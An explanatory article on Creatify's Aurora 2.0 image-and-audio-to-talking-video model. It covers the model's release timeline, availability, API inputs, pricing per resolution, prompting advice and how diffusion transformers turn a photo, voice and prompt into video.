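# Creatify Aurora 2.0: a model that turns one photo and an audio clip into a talking video

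## What Creatify released, and when

Aurora 2.0 is an AI model that turns one still image and one audio recording into a video of a person talking or singing. Creatify, a Californian company that sells software for making video ads, added it to its developer documentation in October 2026. Its predecessor, Aurora 1.0, came out in September 2025. Both models are mainly for people who need an on-screen presenter but would rather not film one.

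A small business that sells desk lamps could use Aurora 2.0 to make a short advertisement. The owner uploads a headshot, a 20-second voice-over describing the lamp, and a line of text about the lighting, the background and the manner of delivery. The model returns a 20-second video in which the person in the headshot speaks the voice-over to the camera, blinking and gesturing. The spoken words come entirely from the recording. The owner then adds the lamp's name and price in an editing program. Creatify also accepts AI-generated portraits, and the voice can be synthetic too. Creatify Labs' *Frontier models for lifelike video* advertises the model for any language. According to ElevenLabs' *Creatify Aurora 2.0*, the product page of a voice-synthesis company that also offers the model, the video runs as long as the audio track, up to just under a minute.

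A talking avatar is a generated video of a person, real or invented, who appears to speak or sing a given audio track. The reference image is the single picture that determines what the person and the scene look like. The model has to generate anything the picture doesn't show, such as the teeth if the person's lips are closed in it, or the side of the face if the head turns in the video. Lip sync is the match between the mouth movements and the sounds, in both timing and shape. For the "p" in "lamp", the lips should close at the moment the viewer hears the sound.

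Creatify's undated launch announcement, *Introducing the Aurora Model*, describes Aurora 1.0 as a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in repeated steps until a video remains. The company's current developer guide calls every Aurora model an "image-to-avatar model" and doesn't describe the method. Version 2.0 very probably also uses diffusion, but that is an inference from its predecessor and from how most video generators work.

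### The company and its customers

Creatify was founded in 2023 and is based in Mountain View, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Its first product, which came before it had its own avatar model, turned a link to a product's web page into a video advertisement. In *Announcing Our $15.5M Series A*, Creatify pitched this by saying that a video ad used to take weeks, cost thousands of dollars and occupy a full creative team.

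The investment firms WndrCo and Kindred Ventures co-led that funding round in May 2025, and Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of the film studio DreamWorks, joined Creatify's board. Creatify reported 1.5 million users in more than 10,000 teams, and annual recurring revenue of over $9 million eighteen months after launch. The press release on Venture Capital Access Online puts total funding at $23 million, names Yinan Na as co-founder and chief executive, and lists Alibaba.com, Comcast and Binance among the customers.

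Most of the growth came from performance marketers, who judge an advertisement by measurable results such as clicks and sales. Sacra says they need dozens of video variants a week for platforms like TikTok and Meta. The rental-listings company Zumper was making more than 1,000 video ads a month with Creatify by the time of the funding round. Creatify says on its avatar product page, *AI Avatars That Actually Look Real*, that another customer, LAIFE, went from testing 10 ads a week to 50.

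These habits explain the appeal of a model like Aurora better than claims about realism do. A filmed presenter has to come back for every new script, but an avatar needs only a new audio recording, so an advertiser can try ten openings for the same lamp and keep the one that sells. When Creatify announced Aurora 1.0, it also proposed other uses, including dubbing films into other languages, singing avatars for musicians, and lessons in which Albert Einstein explains relativity. But it named advertisers, marketers and content creators as its core users, and its customer stories are nearly all about advertising.

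The models come from Creatify Labs, the company's research group, which is led by Ledell Wu, a co-founder of Creatify and its Chief Research Scientist. According to Creatify Labs' *Research at Creatify*, Wu was a research scientist at Facebook AI Research, where she led PyTorch-BigGraph and StarSpace, two tools for turning large collections of items into numerical vectors. She received a Test-of-Time Award in 2023 from ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. At Creatify she leads the research behind Aurora and behind Boreal, the company's family of general video models.

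Creatify Labs' standard is that "if a viewer can tell it is AI, the model is not finished." In its view, most systems animate a mouth, and the harder part is everything else, such as gaze, small changes of expression, head motion and keeping the face consistent from start to finish. The group has also promised to document its training data and its models' limitations, but has so far published little about either for Aurora 2.0.

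### From Aurora 1.0 to Aurora 2.0

Creatify originally called its avatar model Aurora, short for "Audio-Driven Ultra-Realistic Rendering of Reactive Avatars", and added the version number later. Its current developer reference lists three models by their official names: Aurora 1.0 (`aurora_v1` in code), Aurora 1.0 Fast (`aurora_v1_fast`) and Aurora 2.0 (`aurora_v2`).

The announcement of the first model is undated, but other evidence places the release in September 2025. Runware, a company that runs other firms' models for developers, gives the release date as 10 September. Creatify's *Changelog*, which lists changes to the programming interface that other software uses to send requests to its models, dates the addition of `aurora_v1` to September 2025. An older developer guide, Creatify's *Overview*, reproduces the record of a sample job from 18 September 2025, a ten-second video that cost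 20 credits, the unit in which Creatify bills. Creatify charged the same amount at the time for one 15-second block of `aurora_v1`, so the interface was evidently running by the middle of the month.

Creatify added the fast variant in October 2025. It renders more quickly but at lower quality, and it cost half as much, at 10 credits per 15-second block.

Over the following months, Creatify released Aurora on other companies' platforms. The first was ElevenLabs, and Creatify says Aurora was the first avatar model in ElevenLabs' catalogue. Aurora suited the platform because people were already making synthetic voices there and exporting the audio to a separate video tool. Next came fal, which hosts models for developers, and then Runware. Before the fal release, Creatify said, Aurora was available only on ElevenLabs and Creatify's own platform. Creatify's posts give the order of these releases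 but not the exact dates.

In May 2026 Creatify cut the price of both models and began to bill by the second instead of in 15-second blocks. For many users the billing change mattered more than the price cut, because the short advertisements that Creatify's target customers make seldom fill whole blocks. A clip of exactly 15 seconds on Aurora 1.0 fell from 20 credits to 15. The lamp seller's 20-second voice-over, previously billed as two blocks, fell from 40 credits to 20.

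Aurora 2.0 came next, about thirteen months after the first model. It lets users choose a resolution, up to 2K for short clips, and each resolution has its own price. All three Aurora models remain available through one API endpoint, with Aurora 1.0 as the default. Developers must specify `aurora_v2` to use the new version, so software written before October 2026 will keep using the old model until someone changes it.

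### The release date of Aurora 2.0

No dated announcement of 2.0 has surfaced, so the date has to come from smaller traces. They narrow it to a month.

Creatify's changelog had no entry for Aurora 2.0 on 21 September 2026. A later version lists the model under October 2026 without giving a day, although under the same heading it dates a price cut for another product to 11 October. After 21 September, Creatify also added several items under September, including the Boreal models, but not Aurora 2.0. This suggests that the October entry is not just a late write-up of a September release.

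In the October entry, Creatify lists "Aurora 2.0 on the Aurora page", with the settings and prices, and notes that the documentation now covers every parameter. Strictly, then, October is when Creatify documented the model for developers. Some customers may have had access a little earlier, inside Creatify's own application or in a private trial, though there is no public evidence of this.

Creatify Labs was showing Aurora 2.0 on its website with the label "New" by 19 November, and ElevenLabs had a product page for it by 28 November. The demonstration video on that page has a file identifier in the format that a widely used database gives its records, in which the first eight characters encode the time of creation. Those characters suggest a creation date of 27 November 2026. This date is inferred from a file name and could be wrong, but it fits the other dates well.

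The best date for Aurora 2.0's release is therefore October 2026, and the best date for its arrival on ElevenLabs is late November. The two are easy to confuse because the ElevenLabs page is the more polished introduction, and many people will have first seen the model there. Dating the release from that page would put it about a month too late.

### Where the model is available

Creatify Labs names seven outside platforms that carry its models: fal, ElevenLabs, Alibaba Cloud, Runware, OpenArt, Fish Audio and Flora. The list covers both Aurora and Boreal, and Creatify does not specify which models each platform has, so being listed does not show that a platform offers Aurora 2.0.

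| Service | Aurora 1.0 | Aurora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Creatify's programming interface | Yes, standard and fast | Yes, in the documentation since October 2026 |
| ElevenLabs | Yes | Yes, by 28 November 2026 |
| fal | Yes | Unclear: Creatify Labs lists "Aurora" there without a version |
| Runware | Yes, standard and fast | No sign of it |
| Alibaba Cloud, OpenArt, Fish Audio, Flora | Not specified | Not specified |

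Only the first two rows of the last column are firm. Creatify's developer guide now uses Aurora 2.0 in its sample request, so Creatify's own interface is the surest way to reach the model. Runware documents the older models, including *Aurora v1 Fast*, but apparently not the new one. It is less clear whether fal offers Aurora 2.0. Creatify Labs says Aurora is live on fal in the same place where it promotes version 2.0, but it may mean the earlier model, which had already been there for some time.

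A marketer with no programming skills would use Creatify's web application. On 24 November its avatar page still advertised "Aurora" with no version number, but version 2.0 is probably available there too, since Creatify Labs invites visitors to try its models in Creatify.

Creatify Labs reports that these models produce more than 100,000 videos a month and more than 1.6 million seconds of video, or about 465 hours, with 99.9% of renders succeeding. It attaches "per month" only to the number of videos. The seconds almost certainly cover a month too, because if they covered a year at that rate, the average video would last little more than a second. The two monthly figures give an average of about 16 seconds a video, close to the length of the lamp advertisement.

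Those numbers cover everything Creatify Labs offers, including Boreal, which the group prices by the five-second clip. If many of the 100,000 videos are that short, the average talking avatar must run longer than 16 seconds. Aurora's share of the total is not public. Version 2.0 had been in the documentation for seven weeks at most when the figures appeared, so much of the volume probably came from older models.

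## What a user supplies, what comes back and what it costs

ElevenLabs collects the picture, the recording, the text prompt and the choice of resolution through a web form. Developers who use Creatify directly send them in a short structured message. The fields of that message, which Creatify documents, are the best guide to what a user can control.

### One request, step by step

In Creatify's sample request, the picture and the recording are both web links, one to a JPEG and the other to an MP3, so a developer first has to put the files somewhere Creatify's servers can reach. The request takes only one picture, so the lamp seller can't send a second view of the face or a separate photo of the lamp along with the headshot. If the presenter should hold the lamp, and it should look like the real product, the lamp needs to be in that one picture already.

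The video runs as long as the recording, so there is no separate duration setting. If the voice-over ends with three seconds of silence, the video should include those seconds, and Creatify will charge for them.

The text prompt is optional. Creatify suggests using it for camera angle, lighting, mood, setting, expression, pose and movement. The photo already shows some of these, such as lighting and setting, and Creatify doesn't explain what happens if the prompt contradicts it, for example by asking for a grey studio when the photo shows a kitchen. It seems safer to choose a photo with the right setting and use the prompt mainly for behaviour.

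The user can also choose the model version and the resolution, which can be 480p, 720p (the default), 1080p or 2K. The resolution setting applies only to Aurora 2.0, but the interface uses Aurora 1.0 by default. A developer who requests 1080p without naming the model will therefore probably get an Aurora 1.0 video, at the Aurora 1.0 price.

Creatify returns a job ID. The developer's software can check the job's status repeatedly until it reads "done", or it can supply a web address for Creatify to notify when the job ends. Creatify has not published a typical waiting time for 2.0. Eachlabs, a company that resells access to models, says on its *Creatify* page that the median Aurora 1.0 job takes three minutes. Waiting times for 2.0 could be quite different, especially at higher resolutions.

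The finished video is an MP4 file that stays available for at least seven days. Creatify advises customers to download anything they want to keep. Developers can also have the file sent directly to their own cloud storage, in which case Creatify deletes its copy. This suits companies that don't want unreleased advertisements stored on a supplier's servers.

If a job fails, Creatify gives a reason and automatically refunds the credits. It treats a failed delivery to the customer's own storage as a failed job. If the account has too few credits, Creatify refuses the request and charges nothing. These refunds don't cover a video that finishes but looks wrong, for example because the presenter's hands look odd. Creatify Labs' 99.9% success rate presumably counts such videos as successes.

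A user who dislikes the result has to pay for another attempt. The request has no field for a seed, the number that fixes the random starting point of a generated video, so users have no documented way to keep a good performance and change one detail. Runware lets customers of Aurora 1.0 request up to four versions at once, each from a different seed. Creatify's own interface has no such option, so a developer who wants four versions has to send four requests.

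### Length, resolution and frame rate

ElevenLabs lists the maximum video length as 59 seconds, while Creatify lists it as 59.7 seconds in its changelog and 60 in its interface reference. These are almost certainly the same limit, and the 59 and 60 seem to be rounded from 59.7. A recording of 59 seconds or less is the safest choice because it fits all three figures.

The limit for 2K video is much lower. Creatify lists it as 14.375 seconds and ElevenLabs as 14, which again looks like rounding. The lamp seller's 20-second voice-over is therefore too long for 2K. The seller could cut the script, accept 1080p, or join two shorter clips. Both clips would start from the same photo, so the presenter would probably jump back to the original pose at the cut, but an editor could hide the jump behind a close-up of the lamp.

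Creatify does not document the pixel dimensions of these resolutions. A widescreen 720p frame is usually 1,280 by 720 pixels, and a 1080p frame 1,920 by 1,080. The size of a 2K frame is harder to guess because the term means a picture 2,048 pixels wide in cinema, but monitor sellers often use it for 2,560 by 1,440. The second has about 70% more pixels than the first, so a buyer who needs an exact size can check it by rendering a short test clip.

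The frame rate of 2.0 is also undocumented. Creatify's *Aurora*, a promotional page for the first model, gives that model's rate as 24 frames per second. The 14.375-second limit at 2K is weak evidence that 2.0 uses the same rate, because it is exactly 345 frames at 24 frames per second but not a whole number of frames at 25 or 30.

The video's shape matters to advertisers because TikTok shows tall videos and YouTube mostly wide ones. Creatify's application can export Aurora 1.0 videos as 9:16 (tall), 16:9 (wide) or 1:1 (square). For Aurora 2.0, ElevenLabs shows a sample control panel set to 16:9, which suggests that its customers can choose a shape. Creatify's programming interface has no field for shape, so the video probably takes its shape from the reference image. A developer who wants a tall video would probably need to crop the photo before sending it.

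### Prices

Creatify bills for the length of the audio, rounded up to the next whole second, so a 10.4-second recording is billed as 11 seconds. The credits come with a monthly subscription. The Starter plan for developers costs $99 a month for 500 credits, or 19.8 cents each, and the Pro plan costs $299 a month for 2,000 credits, or just under 15 cents each. The dollar figures below assume the customer uses the whole monthly allowance.

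| Model and resolution | Credits per second | Credits for 10.4 seconds | Cost on Starter | Cost on Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora 2.0, 480p | 0.4 | 4.4 | $0.87 | $0.66 |
| Aurora 2.0, 720p | 0.7 | 7.7 | $1.52 | $1.15 |
| Aurora 2.0, 1080p | 1.4 | 15.4 | $3.05 | $2.30 |
| Aurora 2.0, 2K | 2.8 | 30.8 | $6.10 | $4.60 |
| Aurora 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | $2.18 | $1.64 |
| Aurora 1.0 Fast | 0.5 | 5.5 | $1.09 | $0.82 |

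The price of a video of a given length doubles from 720p to 1080p, and again to 2K. The lamp seller's 20-second advertisement costs 14 credits at 720p, or $2.77 on the Starter plan. The longest 1080p video costs 84 credits, or $16.63. The longest 2K video costs 42 credits, the same as a 720p video four times as long.

Rounding up makes little difference to the price of a long video, but it can be worth trimming a short recording. At 2K, a recording of 14.375 seconds is billed as 15 seconds and costs 42 credits, while one of exactly 14 seconds costs 39.2. Trimming the extra 0.375 seconds would save 55 cents on the Starter plan.

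An advertiser who wants to compare ten openings can save credits by drafting at low resolution. Ten 20-second drafts at 480p cost 80 credits and one final version at 1080p costs 28, for a total of 108, compared with 280 for making all ten at 1080p. The final version is a new render, and without a seed to fix the starting point, its gestures and expressions will probably differ from those in the draft. Drafts are therefore better for choosing a script or a photo than for choosing a gesture.

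The other costs of an advertisement are small by comparison. Creatify's *Billing*, a price list from before the release of 2.0, lists a script at one credit and synthetic speech at one credit per 30 seconds. At those rates, the script and voice would raise the cost of the 720p lamp advertisement from 14 credits to 16. Aurora is the premium choice within Creatify. Thirty seconds of Aurora 2.0 at 720p costs 21 credits, while *Billing* lists the company's standard avatars, which are ready-made characters from its library, at 5 credits for up to 30 seconds.

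fal and ElevenLabs don't appear to list a public per-second price for Aurora 2.0. For Aurora 1.0, Creatify gives fal's prices as 10 cents per second at 480p and 14 cents at 720p, also rounded up to whole seconds. The 10.4-second clip would cost $1.54 on fal at 720p, compared with $2.18 through Creatify's Starter plan. Runware charges 7 cents per second for Aurora 1.0 Fast at 480p, which is also less than Creatify's rate on either plan. The outside platforms therefore undercut Creatify on the older model, at least for small customers, and may do the same with the new one.

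Creatify requires developers to subscribe before they can use its programming interface, so someone who wants only one ten-second clip has to pay $99 for it. The $1.52 in the table is realistic only for a customer who makes dozens of clips a month.

On its promotional page for Aurora 1.0, Creatify estimates that a filmed spokesperson costs $3,000 to $15,000 per actor and claims that Aurora does comparable work in 10 minutes for under $4. That price matches the old charge for a 15-second block, which comes to $3.96 on the Starter plan. The same 15 seconds now costs $2.08 with Aurora 2.0 at 720p.

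### Moving from Aurora 1.0 to 2.0

Aurora 2.0 is cheaper for most existing customers. At 720p it costs 30% less per second than Aurora 1.0. At 480p it costs less than Aurora 1.0 Fast, so speed is the main reason to keep using the fast variant, if it is still faster. Only the two highest resolutions, 1080p and 2K, cost more than Aurora 1.0. Both are new options, since Creatify's interface never let developers choose a resolution for Aurora 1.0 and fal's price list for that model stops at 720p.

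Users also lose the prompt guidance scale, a number that sets how closely Aurora 1.0 follows the written description. *Aurora best practices*, a guide by Niyah Ali on Creatify's website, gives its range as 0 to 4 and recommends starting at 1. Lowering the number can loosen a stiff performance. Creatify says Aurora 2.0 ignores it, so software that still sends the number will probably run without an error, and a developer could spend some time adjusting a setting that has no effect.

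Some platforms gave users of Aurora 1.0 a second control of this kind. The *Creatify Aurora* page from RunComfy, another reseller, lists one guidance scale for the text, with a default of 1, and one for the audio, with a default of 2. Creatify documents neither as a working control for 2.0 and doesn't explain the change. It may have found one setting that works well enough for everyone, or the new model's design may leave nothing to adjust. Users of 2.0 have to direct the performance through the prompt, the picture and the recording.

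The change in length is harder to judge. When Creatify announced Aurora 1.0, it promised videos as long as the user's audio, with a consistent character across several minutes of dialogue. Aurora 2.0 has a documented limit of about one minute, but comparing that with an advertised ability may exaggerate the reduction. Artlist, a stock-media company that offers Aurora 1.0, lists its maximum as one minute, so at least some customers of the old model had a similar limit.

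The length limit matters for lessons and dubbed films, which Creatify proposed as uses for the first model, but not for 20-second advertisements. A five-minute lesson would need at least six Aurora 2.0 clips, with a cut between each. At 720p, the lesson would cost about 210 credits, or $42 on the Starter plan, not counting any clips that have to be remade.

### Advice on pictures, voices and prompts

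Creatify has published a fair amount of advice on getting good results, but wrote it for Aurora 1.0. Much of it should also apply to 2.0, since the inputs are the same, but no published tests show which parts do.

Ali says the person in the picture should be clearly visible, but that there are no strict rules about angle or lighting, and that drawings and computer-generated characters work as well as photos. If the movement looks unnatural, Ali suggests trying a picture with a cleaner, more neutral pose. Ali also recommends using pictures with similar framing for a video made of several scenes. This is more useful with Aurora 2.0 than before, because any video over a minute now has to be made in pieces.

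For the voice, Ali recommends clear speech at a moderate speed, with natural pauses between sentences. Slowing the voice slightly usually fixes lip sync that seems a little off, but it also lengthens the recording, which raises the cost. If the lamp seller stretches the voice-over from 20 seconds to 22, the video costs only 1.4 credits more at 720p. But a 58-second script has almost no room to slow down.

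Ali also insists on "Voice Model V3" for synthetic speech and describes older voice models as noticeably worse, but doesn't name the maker. If this means ElevenLabs' third-generation voices, the advice is already dated, because ElevenLabs now promotes a fourth generation. The choice of voice model probably still matters, since Aurora has only the recording to work from and a flat voice gives it little to use.

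The longest part of the advice is about prompts. In its post about fal, Creatify gives "Professional video, good lighting, person talking" as an example of a bad prompt. Its good example specifies a studio interview, a shoulders-up crop, a plain light-grey backdrop, soft and constant lighting, and a presenter who looks into the lens. Every phrase in the good prompt describes something a viewer could check, whereas a phrase like "good lighting" is vague.

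Ali uses nearly the same text as a base prompt and adds a sentence about behaviour to suit the type of video. For a product demonstration, the person shows the label to the camera and occasionally points at it. For a podcast, the person looks to one side, as if at a co-host. For a casual selfie video, one hand stays out of view and the camera shakes slightly.

The base prompt asks for hands below the frame and a body that stays "perfectly still", but several of the additions ask for gestures, so combining it with one of those gives the model contradictory instructions. With Aurora 1.0, the user could at least change the guidance scale and see whether the result improved. With 2.0, it is better to delete the line about stillness before asking the presenter to point at a lamp. The base prompt also begins with "4K", which can only affect the style of the picture, because the resolution setting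 controls its size and stops at 2K.

Ali's most broadly useful tip is to match the mood of the photo, recording and prompt. Ali thinks the most common mistake is combining an upbeat recording with a neutral face and a calm prompt, which makes the performance look inconsistent. An excited voice-over about a lamp needs a photo with a lively expression and a prompt for an energetic performance.

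## How a picture, a voice and a prompt become one moving person

Creatify has only outlined how Aurora 1.0 works. In its launch announcement, Creatify calls the model a diffusion transformer (DiT), which is a diffusion model that removes noise with a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. Aurora 1.0 has three encoders, networks that separately turn the image, the text and the audio into lists of numbers the rest of the model can use. A "special modality information exchange channel" then combines the three, so that the face, the prompt and the voice all shape the same video.

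Creatify doesn't explain how this channel works or give figures for the model's size, its training data or the number of steps it takes to remove the noise. There is even less information about Aurora 2.0. Creatify documents its inputs, outputs and price, but no technical report has turned up, although the Creatify Labs website has a section for "Reports and model notes".

The best way to understand either version is therefore to look at similar systems whose makers have published more. The most detailed account is *Avatar V*, a technical report from HeyGen, a competing avatar company. Avatar V learns a person's appearance from a short video instead of a photo, but it is also a diffusion transformer driven by an audio recording and a text prompt. Both versions of Aurora probably follow the same general steps.

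### From pixels to tokens

A 20-second video at 720p and 24 frames per second has 480 frames of 921,600 pixels each, and each pixel needs three numbers for its colour. That is about 1.3 billion numbers, far too many for a transformer to compare with one another. The model therefore works on a latent, a compressed numerical form of the video. A separate network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) produces the latent and can turn it back into pixels.

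Creatify hasn't published Aurora's compression rate, but MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has published the rate for H3, a general video model it released in August 2026. H3's autoencoder reduces a block 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and four frames long from 3,072 numbers to 24, a 128-fold reduction. The model then groups these blocks two by two into tokens, the units that a transformer processes, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels over four frames. At that rate, the lamp seller's 20-second video at 720p would be about 108,000 tokens.

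The size of a token matters most around the mouth. If the presenter's mouth is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, it fills about six tokens of that size in each group of four frames. In a full-length shot, it might fill one or two. This is probably one reason close-ups tend to work better than wide shots for talking avatars. It also fits the base prompt in Ali's guide, which asks for a shoulders-up crop.

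The reference image goes through the same kind of compression, as a one-frame video. The prompt and the recording each need their own encoder. HeyGen's *TAVR*, the model card for another of the company's avatar models, lists typical parts: the autoencoder from the open video model Wan, the text encoder umT5 and the audio encoder wav2vec 2.0. MiniMax's H3 uses a much larger text encoder, a language model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that can read images as well as text.

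An audio encoder like wav2vec 2.0, trained on many hours of recorded speech, turns a recording into about 50 lists of numbers per second. These lists reflect the speech sounds and, to some extent, the pitch and emphasis. The video model has to match them to the right moments in the video. If the video runs at 24 frames per second and the autoencoder merges every four frames into one latent frame, each latent frame covers a sixth of a second, or about eight audio lists.

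That is coarse compared with speech. For the "b" in "bright", a speaker's lips stay closed for only about a tenth of a second, so they can close and open again within one latent frame. The tokens for that frame have to describe the whole movement, and the autoencoder has to restore the movement when it decodes the frame into four pictures. Good lip sync therefore depends on the compression as well as how closely the model follows the sound.

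### How the inputs reach the video

A transformer passes information between tokens using a calculation called attention. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then uses those weights to average the other tokens' values, and adds the result to the original token. A token at the corner of the mouth might give large weights to the rest of the mouth and to the same spot a moment earlier, and very small weights to the wall behind the presenter.

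Self-attention, which is attention between the video's tokens, keeps the picture consistent because a token showing the left eye can draw on tokens showing the right eye and on those showing both eyes in other frames. Cross-attention uses the same calculation to bring in information from outside the video. For example, a mouth token's query is compared with the audio features, and the features for a "b" sound help produce closed lips.

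HeyGen builds Avatar V from a stack of identical blocks, each of which uses self-attention and cross-attention. Self-attention comes first and covers both the video tokens and the material that shows what the person looks like. Cross-attention then brings in the text and the audio. Another module adds information about how the person moves, and an ordinary layer processes each token separately. The video tokens pass through every block, so the picture, the voice and the prompt influence them repeatedly.

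MiniMax's H3 uses a simpler layout, which puts the text, image, video and audio tokens in one long sequence and relates them all through self-attention, with no separate cross-attention for each type of input. The sound can then depend on the picture as well as the other way round, which H3 needs because it generates its own soundtrack. A talking-avatar model doesn't need this because its audio is fixed before the video is generated.

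Creatify's "exchange channel" could be either of these layouts or a mixture. The word "exchange" suggests that information moves in both directions, as in H3, but it comes from marketing text and is too vague to establish which layout the model uses.

### Learning to remove noise

HeyGen trains Avatar V with a method called rectified flow matching, which many recent video models also use. Training starts from real videos. The training program takes the latent of one such video, draws random noise of the same size, and mixes the two:

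`x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · noise`

Here `x_0` is the clean latent, `noise` is the random noise, and `t` is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportion of noise. The mixture, `x_t`, is the noisy sample. At `t = 0` it is the clean video, and at `t = 1` it is pure noise. As `t` rises, the sample moves in a straight line from one to the other, and its velocity along that line is always the same:

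`velocity = noise − x_0`

The model receives the noisy sample, the value of `t`, and the features of the picture, the text and the recording. From these it has to predict the velocity. Training adjusts the network to make the following error as small as possible, on average over many videos, draws of noise and values of `t`:

`error = ‖ v(x_t, t, c) − (noise − x_0) ‖²`

In this formula, `v` is the network's prediction and `c` is all the inputs together. The double bars with the square mean that the program squares the error in every number of the latent and adds up the results.

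For example, suppose one entry in the clean latent is 2 and the noise drawn for it is −1. Halfway along the line, at `t = 0.5`, the noisy value is 0.5, and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. A model that predicts −3 can recover the clean value by going back half a unit of `t`, which gives 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2.

To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise at `t = 1` and works backwards. It predicts the velocity, takes a small step against it, and predicts again from the slightly cleaner result. One step isn't enough because many different videos could lie behind the same noise, especially at the start, and a network trained on squared error tends to predict their average, which looks blurred. Small steps let the model settle the broad layout first and the fine detail later, when fewer possibilities remain. Avatar V takes 24 steps. vLLM's *MiniMax H3*, a guide to running that model, includes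 a test request that uses 50.

HeyGen concentrates training on the middle noise levels, where it finds that the model has the most to learn. Almost none of the video is visible when it is close to pure noise, and a nearly clean video has little noise left to remove.

HeyGen also found the basic error measure poorly suited to faces, because it gives every part of the frame the same weight. The 100-by-50-pixel mouth from the earlier example takes up about half a percent of a 720p frame, so a model could render the wall and the jacket well, get the mouth wrong, and still have a small average error. HeyGen therefore adds penalties during training for faces that no longer resemble the person, poor lip sync and unnatural motion. Creatify has not said how it trains Aurora, but anyone training an avatar model on this kind of error has the same problem.

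When the noise is gone, the autoencoder turns the latent back into pixels. In Avatar V, a second network sharpens the video before this conversion. The final file combines the generated frames with the user's recording.

### Why the voice moves more than the lips

Earlier lip-sync tools often changed only the mouth in an existing picture or video. A diffusion transformer generates the whole frame, so the result can include movements that tend to accompany certain sounds in the training videos. Speakers often nod, raise their eyebrows or move a hand on a stressed word. They breathe in during pauses and lean forward when they get excited. The model learns these habits without anyone programming them, because reproducing them reduces its errors in training.

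Attention also makes the timing look natural. A speaker who stresses the word "only" usually starts to raise a hand before saying it. Because the model processes several seconds of video and sound together, the tokens for earlier frames can use information from later audio. A system that generated each frame using only the audio up to that point would start the gesture late.

Voice is linked much more loosely to gesture than to lip movement. Saying "b" requires closed lips, but a speaker might stress "only" with a nod, a raised hand or no gesture at all. Two renders of the same recording should therefore have very similar mouth movements and differ more in the hands and head. This is an inference from the method, since Creatify has published no such comparison.

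Creatify says that Aurora 1.0 interprets vocal tone and inflection and matches facial expression and hand gestures to them, but it has released no measurements of this. The claim is plausible for rhythm, loudness and excitement, which a recording carries clearly, but less plausible for gestures that depend on what the words mean. "Press the switch at the back" sounds much like "press the switch at the front", and an audio encoder trained mainly on sounds may not give the model enough information to point the right way. A gesture that matters is therefore best described in the prompt.

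Some developers have added a language model to handle meaning. *KlingAvatar 2.0* (2025), a paper on an avatar model from the Chinese video platform Kling, describes a language model that plans what should happen in each shot and a video model that follows the plan. The paper presents this planning as a promising way to produce finer expressions, more vivid emotions and actions that make sense in the scene. It is unknown whether Aurora 2.0 has such a planner.

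The same design explains Ali's advice to match the mood of the picture, the prompt and the recording. All three feed into the same tokens, and no rule gives one priority over the others. If their moods conflict, the model may produce an excited mouth on an otherwise calm face.

### Why one photo can be enough, and what it leaves out

A single photo contains no movement, so the model has to learn movement in training. HeyGen's training follows the usual order. The model first trains on general video, partly by continuing clips from their first frames, and learns how bodies, clothes and light behave. It then trains on videos of people talking, with the first frame and the audio as inputs. For Avatar V, the company cut more than 100 million training clips from 50 million videos. A model trained on so many speakers can make a good guess at how a new face will look when it speaks, because jaws,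 cheeks and eyelids move in similar ways from person to person.

Creatify describes Aurora 1.0 as "zero-shot", meaning it needs no extra training for each new person. The model applies the general patterns it learned in training to the picture the user uploads. This works well in principle for an invented presenter, because there is no real person to compare the result with. If the lamp seller uses an AI-generated portrait, for example, the model can give it any plausible set of teeth.

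When the photo shows a real person, the model can make mistakes that friends and colleagues would notice. HeyGen argues that a single photo captures only one viewpoint, one kind of lighting and one expression, so the model has to make up everything else. HeyGen has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a product that uses video instead. But the argument is based on what a photo can physically contain, so it applies to any model that works from a single photo.

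Teeth are the clearest example of what the model has to invent when the photo doesn't show it. A person with closed lips in the photo will open them within the first second of speech, and the model may leave out a real gap between the front teeth or straighten a crooked one. A slight smile in the photo gives the model something to copy, at least for the upper front teeth.

Profile views raise a similar problem. The model can only estimate from a frontal photo how far the nose projects, what the ears look like from the side and how the hair falls at the back. The further the head turns, the more the model has to invent. Its guesses can also differ slightly from frame to frame, which contributes to identity drift, the gradual change of a generated person's face or clothes during a video. For a real presenter, a prompt that keeps the face towards the camera is safer.

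If the photo cuts off the presenter's hands, the model has to invent them for any gesture. It can give them a plausible age and skin tone, but it has no information about a wedding ring, a tattoo or a scar. Hands are also hard to draw because they have many joints and one part often hides another. HeyGen reports that hands and teeth were among the first things to become unstable or blurred when it reduced the number of noise-removal steps, so it changed how Avatar V takes each step.

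The same limit applies to products. If the photo shows only the front of the lamp and the presenter turns it round, the model invents the back, and may add a switch that the real lamp doesn't have. In an advertisement, this could matter more than a wrong tooth, because a customer may rely on the invented detail.

Mannerisms are the hardest to recover, because a photo doesn't show them. Some people barely open their mouths when they talk, and others smile on one side first or tilt their heads before a joke. HeyGen points out that the same sequence of speech sounds looks different from one speaker to the next. The recording gives some clues, such as speed and energy. The model fills in the rest with movements typical of the people in its training data, so an avatar made from one photo can look like a person without moving like them.

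More reference material helps a model reproduce a person. HeyGen's Avatar V takes a video lasting from a few seconds to several minutes, and longer videos let it learn the rhythm of a person's speech and gestures as well as the face. In training, HeyGen pairs clips of the same person in different settings, so that the model learns the person's own traits and can't simply copy the scene. In its model card for TAVR, HeyGen reports that short video clips preserve identity significantly better than single images. Creatify chose the convenience of a single photo. A customer can find a usable one in a minute, and many advertisers don't need the presenter to be recognisable.

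### Guidance, and the setting that disappeared

A model trained in this way tends to follow its inputs too weakly. For example, the presenter may move only a little even when the prompt describes a lively delivery. Most diffusion systems correct this with classifier-free guidance. During training, the program sometimes leaves out the text or the audio, so the same network also learns to predict without them. During generation, the system compares the predictions with and without an input and exaggerates the difference.

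With one guidance scale for the text and another for the audio, a common form of the calculation is:

`v = v(none) + s_text · [v(text) − v(none)] + s_audio · [v(text, audio) − v(text)]`

Here `v(none)` is the velocity that the model predicts without the prompt or the recording, `v(text)` is its prediction with the prompt alone, and `v(text, audio)` is its prediction with both. The model usually receives the reference image in all three cases. The first bracket is the change from adding the prompt, and the second is the further change from adding the recording. The guidance scales `s_text` and `s_audio` set how much of each change the system applies.

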